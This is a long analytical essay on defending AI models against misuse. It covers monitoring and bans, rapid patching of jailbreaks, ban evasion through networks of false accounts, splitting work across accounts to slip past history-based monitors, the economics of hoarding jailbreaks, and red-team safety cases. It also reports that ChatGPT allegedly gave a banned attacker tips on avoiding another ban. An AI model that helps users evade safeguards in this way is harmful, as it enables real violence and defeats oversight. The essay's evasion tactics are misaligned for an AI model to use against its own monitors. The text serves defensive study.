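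Greenblatt's plan relies mainly on catching attackers, with rapid response in a supporting role. He suggests a system that reads jailbreak forums, tests the latest methods and generates new training data for the classifiers, with a human approving each update. Many attackers could share one jailbreak, so patching it is useful too, but a ban can come sooner than a patch because the reviewer only has to recognise a dangerous purpose.

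Anthropic has since used vetting in a somewhat similar way. It gives some users access to models without the classifiers that guard against weapons questions, after staff check their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policy and information security. Ordinary users can still ask many biology questions, while Greenblatt's plan would leave the main model with weak knowledge of biology.

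### Why cybercrime gets a looser plan

Thousands or tens of thousands of people already work as paid hackers. Greenblatt reasons that, unless a model is vastly better than they are, it mainly adds harm by making their work cheaper. A developer trying to keep the damage below $100 million might therefore only need to hold harmful cyber queries below 100,000, which works out at $1,000 of damage per query. In biology, a few hundred harmful queries could be unacceptable.

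The main model will probably be capable of cybercrime whatever the developer does, so Greenblatt doesn't propose a separate service for it. The monitoring has to cover everyone, so it must be cheap. Weaker models check every input, while more expensive checks cover a random sample and anything suspicious. Humans review perhaps the most suspicious 0.01%. Identity checks for all customers may be impractical, which makes bans less effective, but the developer can estimate the total damage and introduce identity checks if it exceeds some limit. The aim is to keep crime from becoming much cheaper, and some criminals will get through.

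Recent cases fit this view fairly well. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) summarises the cyber cases in Anthropic's threat report as "cheaper attacks, not new ones". But individual queries can differ greatly from the $1,000 average. After examining 832 banned accounts, Anthropic concluded that orchestration, roughly how well an attacker coordinates an operation, now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers better than technical skill does. A few well-run operations could cause most of the damage with a small share of the queries, so a developer that only counted queries would underestimate them.

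The damage can also continue after the developer patches the jailbreak. An attacker who has already written an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) can keep using it until the victims repair their systems. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will let attackers write exploits very quickly once a flaw and its patch become public, and that slow patching gives them time to get in. It recommends that organisations measure how long they take to update all affected machines and set a target. Updates can break systems, so speed has a downside here too. The developer may patch the jailbreak in two days while a hospital with old computers remains exposed for much longer.

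### Objections to Greenblatt's plan

Greenblatt raises the objection that more than 200 people might try to make biological weapons with the model. If 200 people each have a 0.6% chance of completing their exchanges unseen, there is about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. He answers with a limit on serious cases. If the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts that used the developer's models, the developer must shut down the biology service or make it substantially more reliable.

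This works well under his assumptions. If the attackers came one at a time, there would be a 98% chance of catching the first four and reaching the limit before anyone succeeded. But they might come at the same time, perhaps after someone publishes a new jailbreak, and an investigation might take months to open. The limit also depends on the same monitors as everything else, so if a jailbreak evades them, nobody opens an investigation and the service stays online.

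Greenblatt also posted the argument on the forum LessWrong, as *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*. One reader there agreed with the measures for the near term but doubted that they would work for superhuman models. Such a model might make real progress on a weapon in response to one broad question, so even a few missed exchanges could be dangerous. It would also attract states, which are better attackers but have less reason to target a human-level model because they can hire human experts.

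Greenblatt replied that this seemed right, but that it might happen only after AI had already transformed the world, for example by making all human labour obsolete. His main exception was AI that designs drugs, viruses or proteins and does much of the work from start to finish. He hoped its uses would be narrow enough for a human to screen every request, but still found the prospect "pretty scary overall". The exception now looks more important than his reply suggests, because the Frontier Model Forum expects general-purpose agents to help people run specialised biology programs, and a human can't realistically screen every request to such an agent.

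Another reader, who worked on biological risk evaluations, objected that the original introduction didn't mention the hard part, open-weight models. Greenblatt's plan offers no protection against their misuse. He agreed, said he hoped to prevent the release of dangerous models, and added a note to the post. The reader thought it might already be too late for that. As part of the evaluation work, the reader had trained an open-weight Llama model to help design biological weapons and found its answers far more alarming than the results of a web search.

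Greenblatt thought it unlikely that such a model made a weapon more than four times easier to build. He proposed a randomised trial in which biology undergraduates would do laboratory projects with or without AI, ideally for more than four weeks. The novice trial by Hong and colleagues later used much the same design. Its estimate of a roughly 1.4-fold gain is closer to Greenblatt's view, though the trial tested separate tasks and older models.

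A third reader imagined a biology student who studies viruses to create vaccines and accidentally triggers a temporary ban. The frustrated student might pay more for a competitor with looser safeguards, so companies that ignored more risks could win customers. Human review before a ban should prevent some of these mistakes, but it doesn't remove the competitive pressure. The chikungunya platform shows that people switch to more permissive models. One developer's strict monitoring may therefore have less effect than the formula implies, unless its competitors adopt similar rules.

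### When agents finish in hours

Greenblatt's argument is based on the number of queries, and until recently making many queries usually took a long time. AI agents weaken this connection because an agent can carry out hundreds of steps unattended after a single instruction. A monitor still has plenty to examine, provided that it checks the agent's steps and not just the user's messages. But human reviewers may have only hours to respond instead of weeks.

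Suppose the attacker who needs 100 exchanges uses an agent that completes all of them in two hours. A reviewer who takes three hours to respond can't stop the attack, even if the monitor raises an alarm at the first step. A better monitor wouldn't help, so the response has to be at least partly automatic.

*SoK* describes a system that responds when an agent's behaviour looks wrong, for example because it suddenly deletes many files or sends data to unusual places. The system pauses the agent's tools, or lets it only simulate actions, until a human approves. It also revokes the agent's temporary passwords and restricts its network access, but keeps a record of the session for investigators. This suits rapid response because a pause is easier to reverse than a ban. But if false alarms pause 0.1% of a million harmless sessions, 1,000 users have to wait for somebody to review their work, and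 a company may be tempted to make the system less sensitive.

Agents shorten some attacks more than others. Laboratory work still gives investigators some time because an agent can't make cells grow faster, but blocking the jailbreak won't help once the attacker has the full plan. A computer attack may have no such delay. Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the GTG-1002 espionage operation. If agents can finish similar operations in an afternoon, an investigation that long will mostly help protect later victims.

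The table below gives rough judgements about where rapid response is enough. They assume that the developer can detect the jailbreak at all.

| Harm | How fast it follows | Can anyone undo it? | Exchanges needed | Is rapid response enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive text | At once | Mostly; websites can remove it | One | Yes, because each failure does little harm |
| Scam messages | Days to weeks | Partly; banks can recover some money | Many, with more harm from each | Yes, together with monitoring and bans |
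| Ordinary malicious software | Hours to days | Partly; victims can restore systems but not recall stolen data | Tens to hundreds | Usually, if the developer also acts against accounts |
| Break-in by an AI agent | Hours | Hardly, once the attacker has copied the data | One instruction, then many automated steps | Only if the system can pause the agent automatically |
| Exploit for a critical flaw in widely used software | Hours to days | Slowly; every organisation has to update its machines | Possibly one | No |
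| Known biological weapon, made by a novice | Weeks to months, because of laboratory work | No | Probably hundreds, but possibly fewer than 30 | Not alone; it can support strong safeguards |
| Novel biological weapon, made by experts | Months of laboratory work after the key advice | No | Possibly a handful | No |

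## How do persistence, money and extra accounts change the answer?

A persistent misuser with some money can replace banned accounts, divide the work among several accounts and models, or save a good jailbreak until a stronger model comes out. The estimates so far mostly assume instead that a ban ends an attack and that each attacker is one user of one model.

### What a ban costs an attacker

In the earlier example, an attacker who needs 100 exchanges and has a 5% chance of detection at each one has only a 0.6% chance of finishing undetected. But an attacker who opens a new account after each ban and keeps the answers collected so far still finishes, after about five bans (100 × 0.05).

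Whether bans deter this attacker therefore depends on the price of a new account. If a working account costs $20, replacing five costs $100, which would deter almost nobody. If it costs $6,000, five replacements use up the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow their novice. Better detection also achieves less against this attacker than against someone with a single account. Raising the detection rate from 5% to 20% means about twenty bans instead of five, but replacing twenty accounts at $20 each costs only $400.

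Bans also delay the attacker, which gives the developer more time to respond. Each detection can give the developer an example of the jailbreak. An attacker who needs three days to set up each new account loses about two weeks over five bans, which is longer than Anthropic says it often needs to fix a weakness in its classifiers. The jailbreak may stop working before the attacker finishes. An attacker with spare accounts ready avoids this delay, and the delay doesn't help against one who relies on a cover story, because there is no jailbreak to patch.

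The operator of the chikungunya platform came back within days of a ban, but an individual can also return without an organisation. On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after an automated system flagged it and staff reviewed it. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president for global policy, disclosed in a letter to the Canadian government that the attacker had also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it didn't detect her, and the company found the second account only after her name became public. ChatGPT had reportedly given her tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026).

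The letter doesn't describe what she did with the second account, so it doesn't show whether a more effective ban would have made a difference. It also gives no sign that she needed much money or technical skill to return.

### Networks of false accounts

The largest documented cases of ban evasion involve distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI labs (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) used about 24,000 false accounts to distill Claude without permission. Labs got access through resellers, whose networks replaced each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once.

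By September 2026, Anthropic had attributed similar campaigns to several more Chinese companies. Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fake accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The table below gives Anthropic's published figures and the average use per account calculated from them.

| Campaign | False accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
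|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million a day | About 850 a day |
| Moonshot, forwarding its own customers' requests for ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 270 |
| Zhipu, over ten days | 273 | About 770,000 | About 2,800 |

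Even the lowest average, 56 exchanges per account, is more than half of what the attacker in the example needs. Most of these exchanges were about programming and reasoning, which attract less suspicion than questions about pathogens, so a weapons team would probably lose its accounts sooner. But it would also need far fewer accounts, and could perhaps rent a few from the same kind of reseller.

Outsiders can't check most of these figures. The three labs accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the accusations, and Anthropic uses the cases to argue for American controls on chip exports. Just Security reports that OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, lent the accusations some support by telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

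Some attackers use another person's identity instead of inventing one. Anthropic reports that criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole an API key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In the developer's records, such activity appears to come from the key's owner. Cancelling the key stops the thief for the moment, but it can also interrupt the work of the legitimate customer it was stolen from.

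### Work spread over accounts and models

An attacker can also avoid detection by making each conversation look harmless. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that attackers can often get substantial help with a forbidden task through requests that look harmless individually, and that such requests are harder to detect than ordinary jailbreaks.

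They therefore built a monitor that judges a user's whole history. A small classifier scores how suspicious each request looks, and the system keeps each user's 30 highest-scoring requests, however old they are. When a new request arrives, a language model reads these 30 together and decides whether the user seems to be working on something harmful. If so, the system refuses everything that user asks from then on. Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the latest ones, because old evidence stays in the record as the user keeps chatting.

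Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests. The harmless users asked about related technical subjects, which makes the test fairly demanding. They measured AUC, the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor would score 1. With Llama-3-70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for whole histories. With a smaller model it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so a developer that uses a smaller model as its monitor may gain little from checking whole histories. Attackers who adapted to the monitor could still considerably increase the number of false alarms.

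The monitor also has to link requests that come from the same person. Suppose it stops a user at the tenth suspicious request. An attacker who needs 100 such requests can avoid this by spreading them over twelve accounts, with fewer than ten on each. The monitor still helps, because the attacker now has to pay for twelve identities. If it stopped users at the fifth suspicious request, the attacker would need 25 identities. Monitoring and expensive identities therefore work much better together than separately. Brown and colleagues similarly suggest that developers check identities or payments more strictly.

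Developers can also try to link accounts run by the same group. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. It has built tools to find such clusters of accounts. But the labs stood out partly because they sent huge numbers of similar requests. Five people working on a weapon with a dozen accounts would leave a much fainter pattern, and their accounts might not share any payment details.

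Resellers create the opposite problem, because one account can carry requests from a dozen unrelated customers, as in Anthropic's orthopoxvirus case. A virologist's questions then end up in the same history as another customer's homework questions, and the monitor may miss the virologist or cut off everyone using the account. The monitor also can't work for customers whose conversations the developer has agreed not to keep.

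No developer can monitor the part of a project that runs on a competitor's model or an open-weight one. Zhipu, for example, tried to copy Claude Fable's cyber abilities but gave up after the safeguards got in the way. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought these had weaker safeguards.

### Saving a jailbreak for a stronger model

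A jailbreak that works today may be worth more next year, when it could unlock a more capable model. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a July 2026 blog post, presents a simple mathematical model of the choice between using a jailbreak now and saving it. It argues that developers may be overestimating their safeguards because attackers may be saving their strongest methods.

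While the attacker waits, the developer may block the jailbreak. If its half-life is *h* months, the chance that it still works after *D* months is 2^(−D/h). Meanwhile, AI models improve. If their capability doubles every *t* months, the post assumes that each doubling adds one more unit of value. A jailbreak that would earn $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two, so after *D* months its value has grown by a factor of 1 + D/t. Multiplying the two gives the expected value of waiting, compared with using the jailbreak now:

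value = 2^(−D/h) × (1 + D/t)

Waiting longer benefits the attacker while the value of a working jailbreak is growing faster, in percentage terms, than the chance of having one is shrinking. The value grows at a rate of 1/(t + D) per month, which falls as the wait D gets longer. The chance shrinks at a constant rate of ln 2/h, where ln 2 is about 0.69. The two rates are equal when t + D = h/ln 2, so the best wait is the jailbreak's average life, h/ln 2, minus one doubling time, t, or zero if that is negative.

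The post uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. The table shows the results for different half-lives.

| Half-life of the unused jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works by then | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | The same |
| 6 months | About 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
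| 12 months | About 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | About 30 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

Waiting benefits the attacker on average only when the jailbreak's half-life exceeds about three months. With a half-life of six months, the best wait is 4.4 months, but the attacker gains only about 22% on average and has a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. A criminal who needs money might reasonably use the jailbreak now. If there is also a 5% chance each month that the police arrest the attacker or the attacker loses interest, the best wait falls to about 1.7 months.

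The half-life here is for jailbreaks that nobody has used yet. Rapid response works from jailbreaks that developers have seen, so a patch shortens the life of a secret one only if it also blocks unseen methods, or if somebody else finds and discloses the same method. Peng and colleagues' retrained classifier did well against altered versions of familiar attacks, so a saved jailbreak that resembles a public one may not last long. One that works on a new principle could keep working even if the developer released updates every 24 hours.

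### Do attackers really wait?

The model describes what a patient, calculating attacker would do, but it provides no evidence that anyone is hoarding jailbreaks. The post only calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups do so. The formula also favours waiting, because it assumes that a jailbreak is equally likely to fail in any month. New models often arrive with new safeguards, so a jailbreak may be most likely to fail when the model its owner has been waiting for is launched. Anthropic, for example, strengthened its classifiers against distillation when it launched Fable 5.

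Another assumption is that the attacker must choose between using the jailbreak now and saving it for later, but someone who can use it now without being detected can do both. The companies that copied Claude seem to have behaved this way. MiniMax was already collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours it had moved nearly half its traffic to that model. Saving a jailbreak for later makes more sense when the developer's monitoring is good, because using it is then likely to reveal it. However, Anthropic detected MiniMax, and its records would not include a group that was still waiting.

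The value of waiting also depends on what the attacker wants. A fraudster whose scam messages are already convincing gains little from a stronger model, while someone who wants a novel weapon that no current model can help with has a strong reason to wait. The post assumes that a jailbreak's value grows by one unit with each doubling of capability, but acknowledges that it could grow faster or level off. If the value doubled each time instead, the attacker would do best to use the jailbreak at once if its half-life is shorter than capability's doubling time, and otherwise to keep waiting indefinitely.

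To look for signs of hoarding, researchers could take new jailbreaks that appear soon after a stronger model is released and test them on older models with the safeguards those models had at the time. If a jailbreak would have worked a year earlier, someone may have been saving it, or may have only just discovered it. Enough of these tests would at least show how long unused jailbreaks tend to keep working, which is the most important missing input to the quantitative model. In the meantime, it seems sensible for developers to have extra reviewers ready when they release a much more capable model, because attackers could start using several saved jailbreaks at once.

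### The comparison with software exploits

People who break into computers face a similar choice about zero-day exploits, which use software flaws that the vendor hasn't publicly fixed. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) analysed a private collection of more than 200 of these exploits from 2002 to 2016. They lasted 6.9 years on average after discovery. About a quarter lasted 1.5 years or less, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. In a typical stockpile, other people found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws within a year.

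If an unused jailbreak lasted 6.9 years on average, the formula would give a best wait of about six and a half years, but jailbreaks probably don't last nearly that long. A developer can protect every user at once by updating a classifier on its own servers, and it replaces the underlying model every few months. Thousands of hobbyists also test the same few chatbots, so somebody is more likely to find the same method. The exploits in the study may also have been better than average because, as The Intercept (2017) noted, they were the kind people sell on the grey market.

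There is apparently no comparable collection of jailbreaks. Some of the best public prompts that Shen and colleagues tested in 2023 still worked after months online, even though anyone could read them. Developers have since become faster at blocking jailbreaks, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a software flaw that reliably indicated how long its exploit would last. The same may be true of jailbreaks, so an attacker who plans to save one for a year would be safer with several, but keeping several takes money. RAND estimated in another report that keeping at least five cyber weapons in working order would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon each year. Jailbreaks should be much cheaper, but a stockpile still suits a state-linked team better than a novice or an ordinary criminal.

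### Identity checks

An identity check can attach a ban to a person instead of an account. An attacker who has to show a passport, and won't use someone else's, can't open a new account after a ban, so their chance of completing 100 exchanges falls back to 0.6%. That should stop most casual users and some novices. It might have stopped the Tumbler Ridge attacker from getting a second account, unless she had borrowed somebody's documents.

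Identity checks do much less against organised criminals. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's threat report got past them at financial exchanges and online marketplaces, in some cases by exploiting checks that real people had completed. A thief with a stolen API key uses the account of a customer who has already passed, and a state can issue its own passports. For these attackers, the check mainly raises the price of an identity. That still helps against fraud, because the attacker needs many accounts and expects a limited profit from each.

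An identity check on everyone would wrongly reject some legitimate users. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and an error rate of 1% across 300 million people would lock out 3 million. Others may have good reasons not to give their name, such as a person asking about an abusive partner. Anthropic instead asks for identification when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and bans accounts that don't provide it. This spares most people, but a careful attacker can avoid the check by showing none of those signs.

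In February 2026 Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up false accounts. The added work falls on students and small companies, who tend to have the least paperwork to prove who they are.

### Vetted access for professionals

Vetted access combines an identity check with questions about a person's employer and work. After its biology investigations, Anthropic concluded that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. This is because, in its toxin cases, a classifier couldn't reliably infer the scientists' intent from their questions.

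Such a programme should stop novices and anyone who makes up a laboratory as a cover story. It would probably also have kept out the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases, but only because they worked in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. It wouldn't have revealed what they intended. The Soviet researchers at Biopreparat who believed their work was defensive would have honestly said so if asked about its purpose.

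Vetted accounts are also worth stealing because they have fewer restrictions. Anthropic reports that criminal groups have targeted AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes to reach restricted models. The criminal who got past the exchanges' identity checks also attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. But in a programme with thousands of members, a single member who is careless with passwords could give an attacker access, so the developer has to keep monitoring members after approving them.

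That monitoring is part of the burden on scientists. Anthropic wants to retain some data from such users to detect misuse, so researchers would have to leave unpublished ideas on a company's servers. Companies would also gain considerable influence over who can use the best research tools. An independent biologist, or one in a country the company avoids, might have no way to qualify. These burdens seem acceptable for questions about dangerous pathogens, provided that the restricted topics remain narrow and rejected applicants can appeal.

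### Bounties

A bounty for reporting jailbreaks is the most direct way to shorten the time a secret one keeps working. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that somebody else finds and reports the attacker's method, and that nothing else would stop it from working. The attacker then does best to wait about 5.2 months before using it. If a larger bounty raises the chance to 20%, the best wait falls to about five days, so the attacker would do better to use the jailbreak on today's weaker model, where it can do less harm and the developer has a chance to notice it.

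Bounties attract hobbyists and researchers who would otherwise publish a method or keep it to themselves. Anthropic's largest rewards are a lot of money for someone who looks for jailbreaks in their spare time. They won't tempt a state-linked team, or a criminal who expects to earn more by using the jailbreak.

Participants may also be dishonest. According to Anthropic, one attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. Someone could also use a jailbreak for months, then sell it to the developer when it was about to stop working. The developer should probably still pay, since it can then fix the problem, but it should also search its records for earlier uses of the jailbreak.

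Bounties burden ordinary users very little. Most of the burden falls on the developer, whose staff have to check many worthless reports, and on honest participants, who may have to identify themselves and keep their findings secret while they wait for a fix.

### Sharing intelligence and calling the police

Companies can also warn one another about attackers. Anthropic shares technical indicators, such as details of the infrastructure that fake accounts use, with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. In some of its distillation cases, other companies had noticed the same attackers on their own services, which helped Anthropic identify them. Sharing this information is the main defence against people who move to a competitor after a ban or split a project among several companies. It works best against large networks that reuse infrastructure, poorly against a small group that uses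 fresh identities at each company, and not at all against people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

Sharing lists of banned users makes mistaken bans more serious. A researcher banned by mistake at one company can normally go to another, but if companies copied each other's lists, the same mistake could shut that person out of every major model. Companies could avoid much of this harm by treating another company's warning as a reason to investigate, then deciding for themselves whether to ban the user.

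All of these measures leave the attacker free to try again unless someone acts against the person as well as the account. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI considered telling the police in June 2025 but saw no sign of credible and imminent planning, which was its threshold. It has since loosened its criteria to cover users who pose a risk without having discussed a target, method or time, and O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account today. British Columbia's premier called this "cold comfort" for the families, according to AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

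A report to the police could stop a lone attacker who would respond to a ban by opening a new account, but it is unlikely to stop a team that works for its own government. Looser reporting criteria will also send police to more people who were writing fiction or describing violent thoughts they would never act on, and some people in distress may stop talking to a chatbot that could have directed them to help. OpenAI says mental health and behavioural experts now help it assess difficult cases, but O'Leary's letter gives no figures on how often the company's reports to the police are justified.

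## How can a developer show that its safeguards hold against a stated attacker?

Identity checks, bans, bounties and patches all make an attacker spend more time or money. Before releasing a dangerous model, a developer has to judge whether these measures together are enough to keep the risk acceptable. A safety case presents that judgement as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level.

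In an example published in May 2025, Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer whose model could give real help with a dangerous project if it had no safeguards. The developer therefore can't argue that the model is too weak to matter, and has to show that the safeguards reduce the risk to roughly that of a less capable model.

### From a stated attacker to an expected harm

The developer first replaces a phrase such as "high risk" with a numerical limit, for instance on expected deaths or dollars of damage per year. Clymer and colleagues do not specify the limit.

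The developer then specifies the attacker. In the example, the attacker is the novice from the earlier threat model, who has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Experts on the threat choose a specific route to harm, such as writing a computer virus, and draft the harmful requests that someone taking that route would make. The people who build the safeguards don't see these requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to the test.

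Next, a red team tries to get the model to answer the requests. Its members can reword a request, split it into parts or start with the easiest requests, and they can use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks that are for sale. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the unguarded model. For each member, the developer plots the number of answered requests against the hours spent getting past the safeguards. One member might have five answers after 20 hours and ten after 60.

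Bans would interrupt the red-team members' work and make the results erratic, so the developer measures their effect separately. It tells members when it would have banned them and, for each ban, adds the time it takes to get a new account. A second red team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks. It can't use illegal methods such as stolen passports, so experts estimate how much those would help. If a new account takes 15 hours and the member above would have lost four accounts, the ten answers take 120 hours instead of 60.

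The last step is an uplift model, which converts these hours into expected harm. Experts estimate how many people attempt the attack each year (*a*), how much harm one success does (*D*), how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and how likely someone is to succeed after trying for a given time. The formula is:

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who tries for a time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how common it is for attackers to give up after that time. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates the expected harm once with its guarded model available and once without any AI assistant. The difference is the harm the model adds, which the developer compares with the threshold.

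The safeguards affect the formula through *p(t)*. Suppose an attacker with an unguarded model would need 40 days to reach a certain chance of success, and getting the same answers past the safeguards takes another 25 days. The attacker then reaches that chance after 65 days, unless they give up first.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Imagine that 100 people a year try to make a weapon. Of these, 70 give up after one month, 25 after six months and five after two years. The safeguards delay each of them by two months. All the figures in the table are invented.

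| Attackers give up after | Number of attackers | Chance of success without AI | With an unguarded model | With a guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 6 months | 25 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 24 months | 5 | 2% | 5% | 4.8% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.125** | **0.57** | **0.39** |

The 70 impatient attackers give up before they get past the safeguards. The 25 who last six months have four months left to use the model, so their chance falls from 1% to 0.6%. The five most persistent still have 22 months, and their chance hardly changes.

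The unguarded model adds 0.445 expected successes a year (0.57 − 0.125), and the guarded one adds 0.265, about 40% less. If each success killed 1,000 people, the safeguards would save an average of 180 lives a year. But the five most persistent attackers account for 62% of the remaining expected successes (0.24 of 0.39), up from 44% without safeguards.

Stronger safeguards would make this more lopsided. If evasion took six months, the middle group would get no use from the model and their chance would fall back to 0.1%. The five would have 18 months left, and if that gave them a 4% chance, the model would add 0.1 expected successes a year, all from these five people. Slowing evasion is therefore very useful against most attackers, but a developer worried about the few patient attackers may gain more from identity checks, reports to the police or controls on laboratory materials.

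The result is also sensitive to guesses about how long attackers will keep trying. Suppose the developer's threshold for releasing the model is 0.3 added successes a year, so the original safeguards pass at 0.265. If ten of every hundred attackers, instead of five, are willing to try for two years, and 65 instead of 70 give up after one month, the figure rises to 0.405 and the same safeguards fail.

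### How the case handles patches

The safety case must also show how much the developer's daily updates and purchases of jailbreaks help. This is hard to show because a red-team member who finds a universal jailbreak could get the whole list of requests answered in one afternoon, before any update.

Clymer and colleagues think a real novice could use only a few answers a day, because the novice would spend the rest of the time working on the project. In their test, the developer therefore updates the safeguards every 24 hours or after a red-team member gets three answers, whichever comes first. This schedule is reasonable if the attacker has to try out each answer in a laboratory, but it overstates how well the safeguards work if the attacker can collect answers in bulk or uses an AI agent.

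If the red team rarely finds jailbreaks, the developer has few chances to test its patches. In that case, it can make many edited versions of each jailbreak, give them to different red team members, and check how often the versions still work, even partly, after an update.

Red-teaming continues after release, when many more people are looking for weaknesses. If the estimated risk is rising toward the threshold, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or, in the extreme case, restrict access to the model. Clymer and colleagues call this period arbitrary and use it to represent however long a developer conservatively expects to need.

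To check whether responding within a month is fast enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that completely defeats the safeguards some time after release. With their example settings, the yearly risk took three months to pass the threshold because attackers still needed time to finish their projects, so a one-month response would be fast enough. They acknowledge that a month would be far too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem.

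The month for correction starts only when the developer learns that the risk is rising. If a jailbreak circulated privately for more than two months before then, the developer would use up the three-month margin before it finished the correction. A jailbreak known to one attacker would raise the total risk much less than in the simulation, since other attackers would still face working safeguards. The worst case is probably a method that spreads among people with harmful aims without reaching anyone who would report or sell it to the developer.

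### How much effort have testers needed?

The two-month evasion time above is invented, so it is worth comparing with testers' measurements. Anthropic has used bounties to test its constitutional classifiers, which it trains on written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

One set of these classifiers withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, but total hours can be misleading. If 100 testers each spend 30 hours and none succeeds, the true rate could still statistically be as high as about one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a novice working full-time for two months (about 350 hours) would have about a 30% chance of success, assuming novices are as good as the testers and every hour is equally promising. Many short attempts are therefore weaker evidence about a persistent misuser than the total suggests, particularly if people get better with practice.

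The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts take to get past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert got past the first model's protections against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second model took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. That is about a 40-fold improvement, although AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so it can't show how well the newest ones would resist attack.

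Protection also varies greatly between types of misuse and between companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described a model that took his team at AISI about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harms. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. A developer that measured only biological misuse could badly overestimate its protection against fraud, for example. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric".

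AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts, but it is hard to tell from these results how much longer. A novice would have to be about 50 times slower for seven expert hours to become two months of full-time work. That is possible, since many novices would never find a new method. But if evasion took a novice only a week, interpolating between the invented chances above would give about 0.54 expected successes a year, almost as many as with no safeguards.

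The effort needed to jailbreak a system can also fall suddenly. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anyone with access to such a tool would need far less skill than the experts in the earlier tests, so a developer can't assume that a past measurement in human hours still holds.

### Measuring the cost in dollars

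FAR.AI, a research non-profit, has tried to estimate the cost of jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke widely known jailbreaks into their components and tested 1,000 random combinations, plus 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one of these fields.

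The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average estimated cost of $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each. The red-teamer's combinations produced many more, with 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method found any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If one exists for these models, finding it by the same random search would probably cost more than $14,000, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results.

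Even $14,000 is less than half of the $30,000 budget that Clymer and colleagues give their novice. The comparison is rough, because the estimate assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit, and $14,000 is a minimum for a search that never succeeded. The novice also needs money for equipment and materials. Still, this result alone doesn't show that a universal jailbreak would cost more than a novice can spend.

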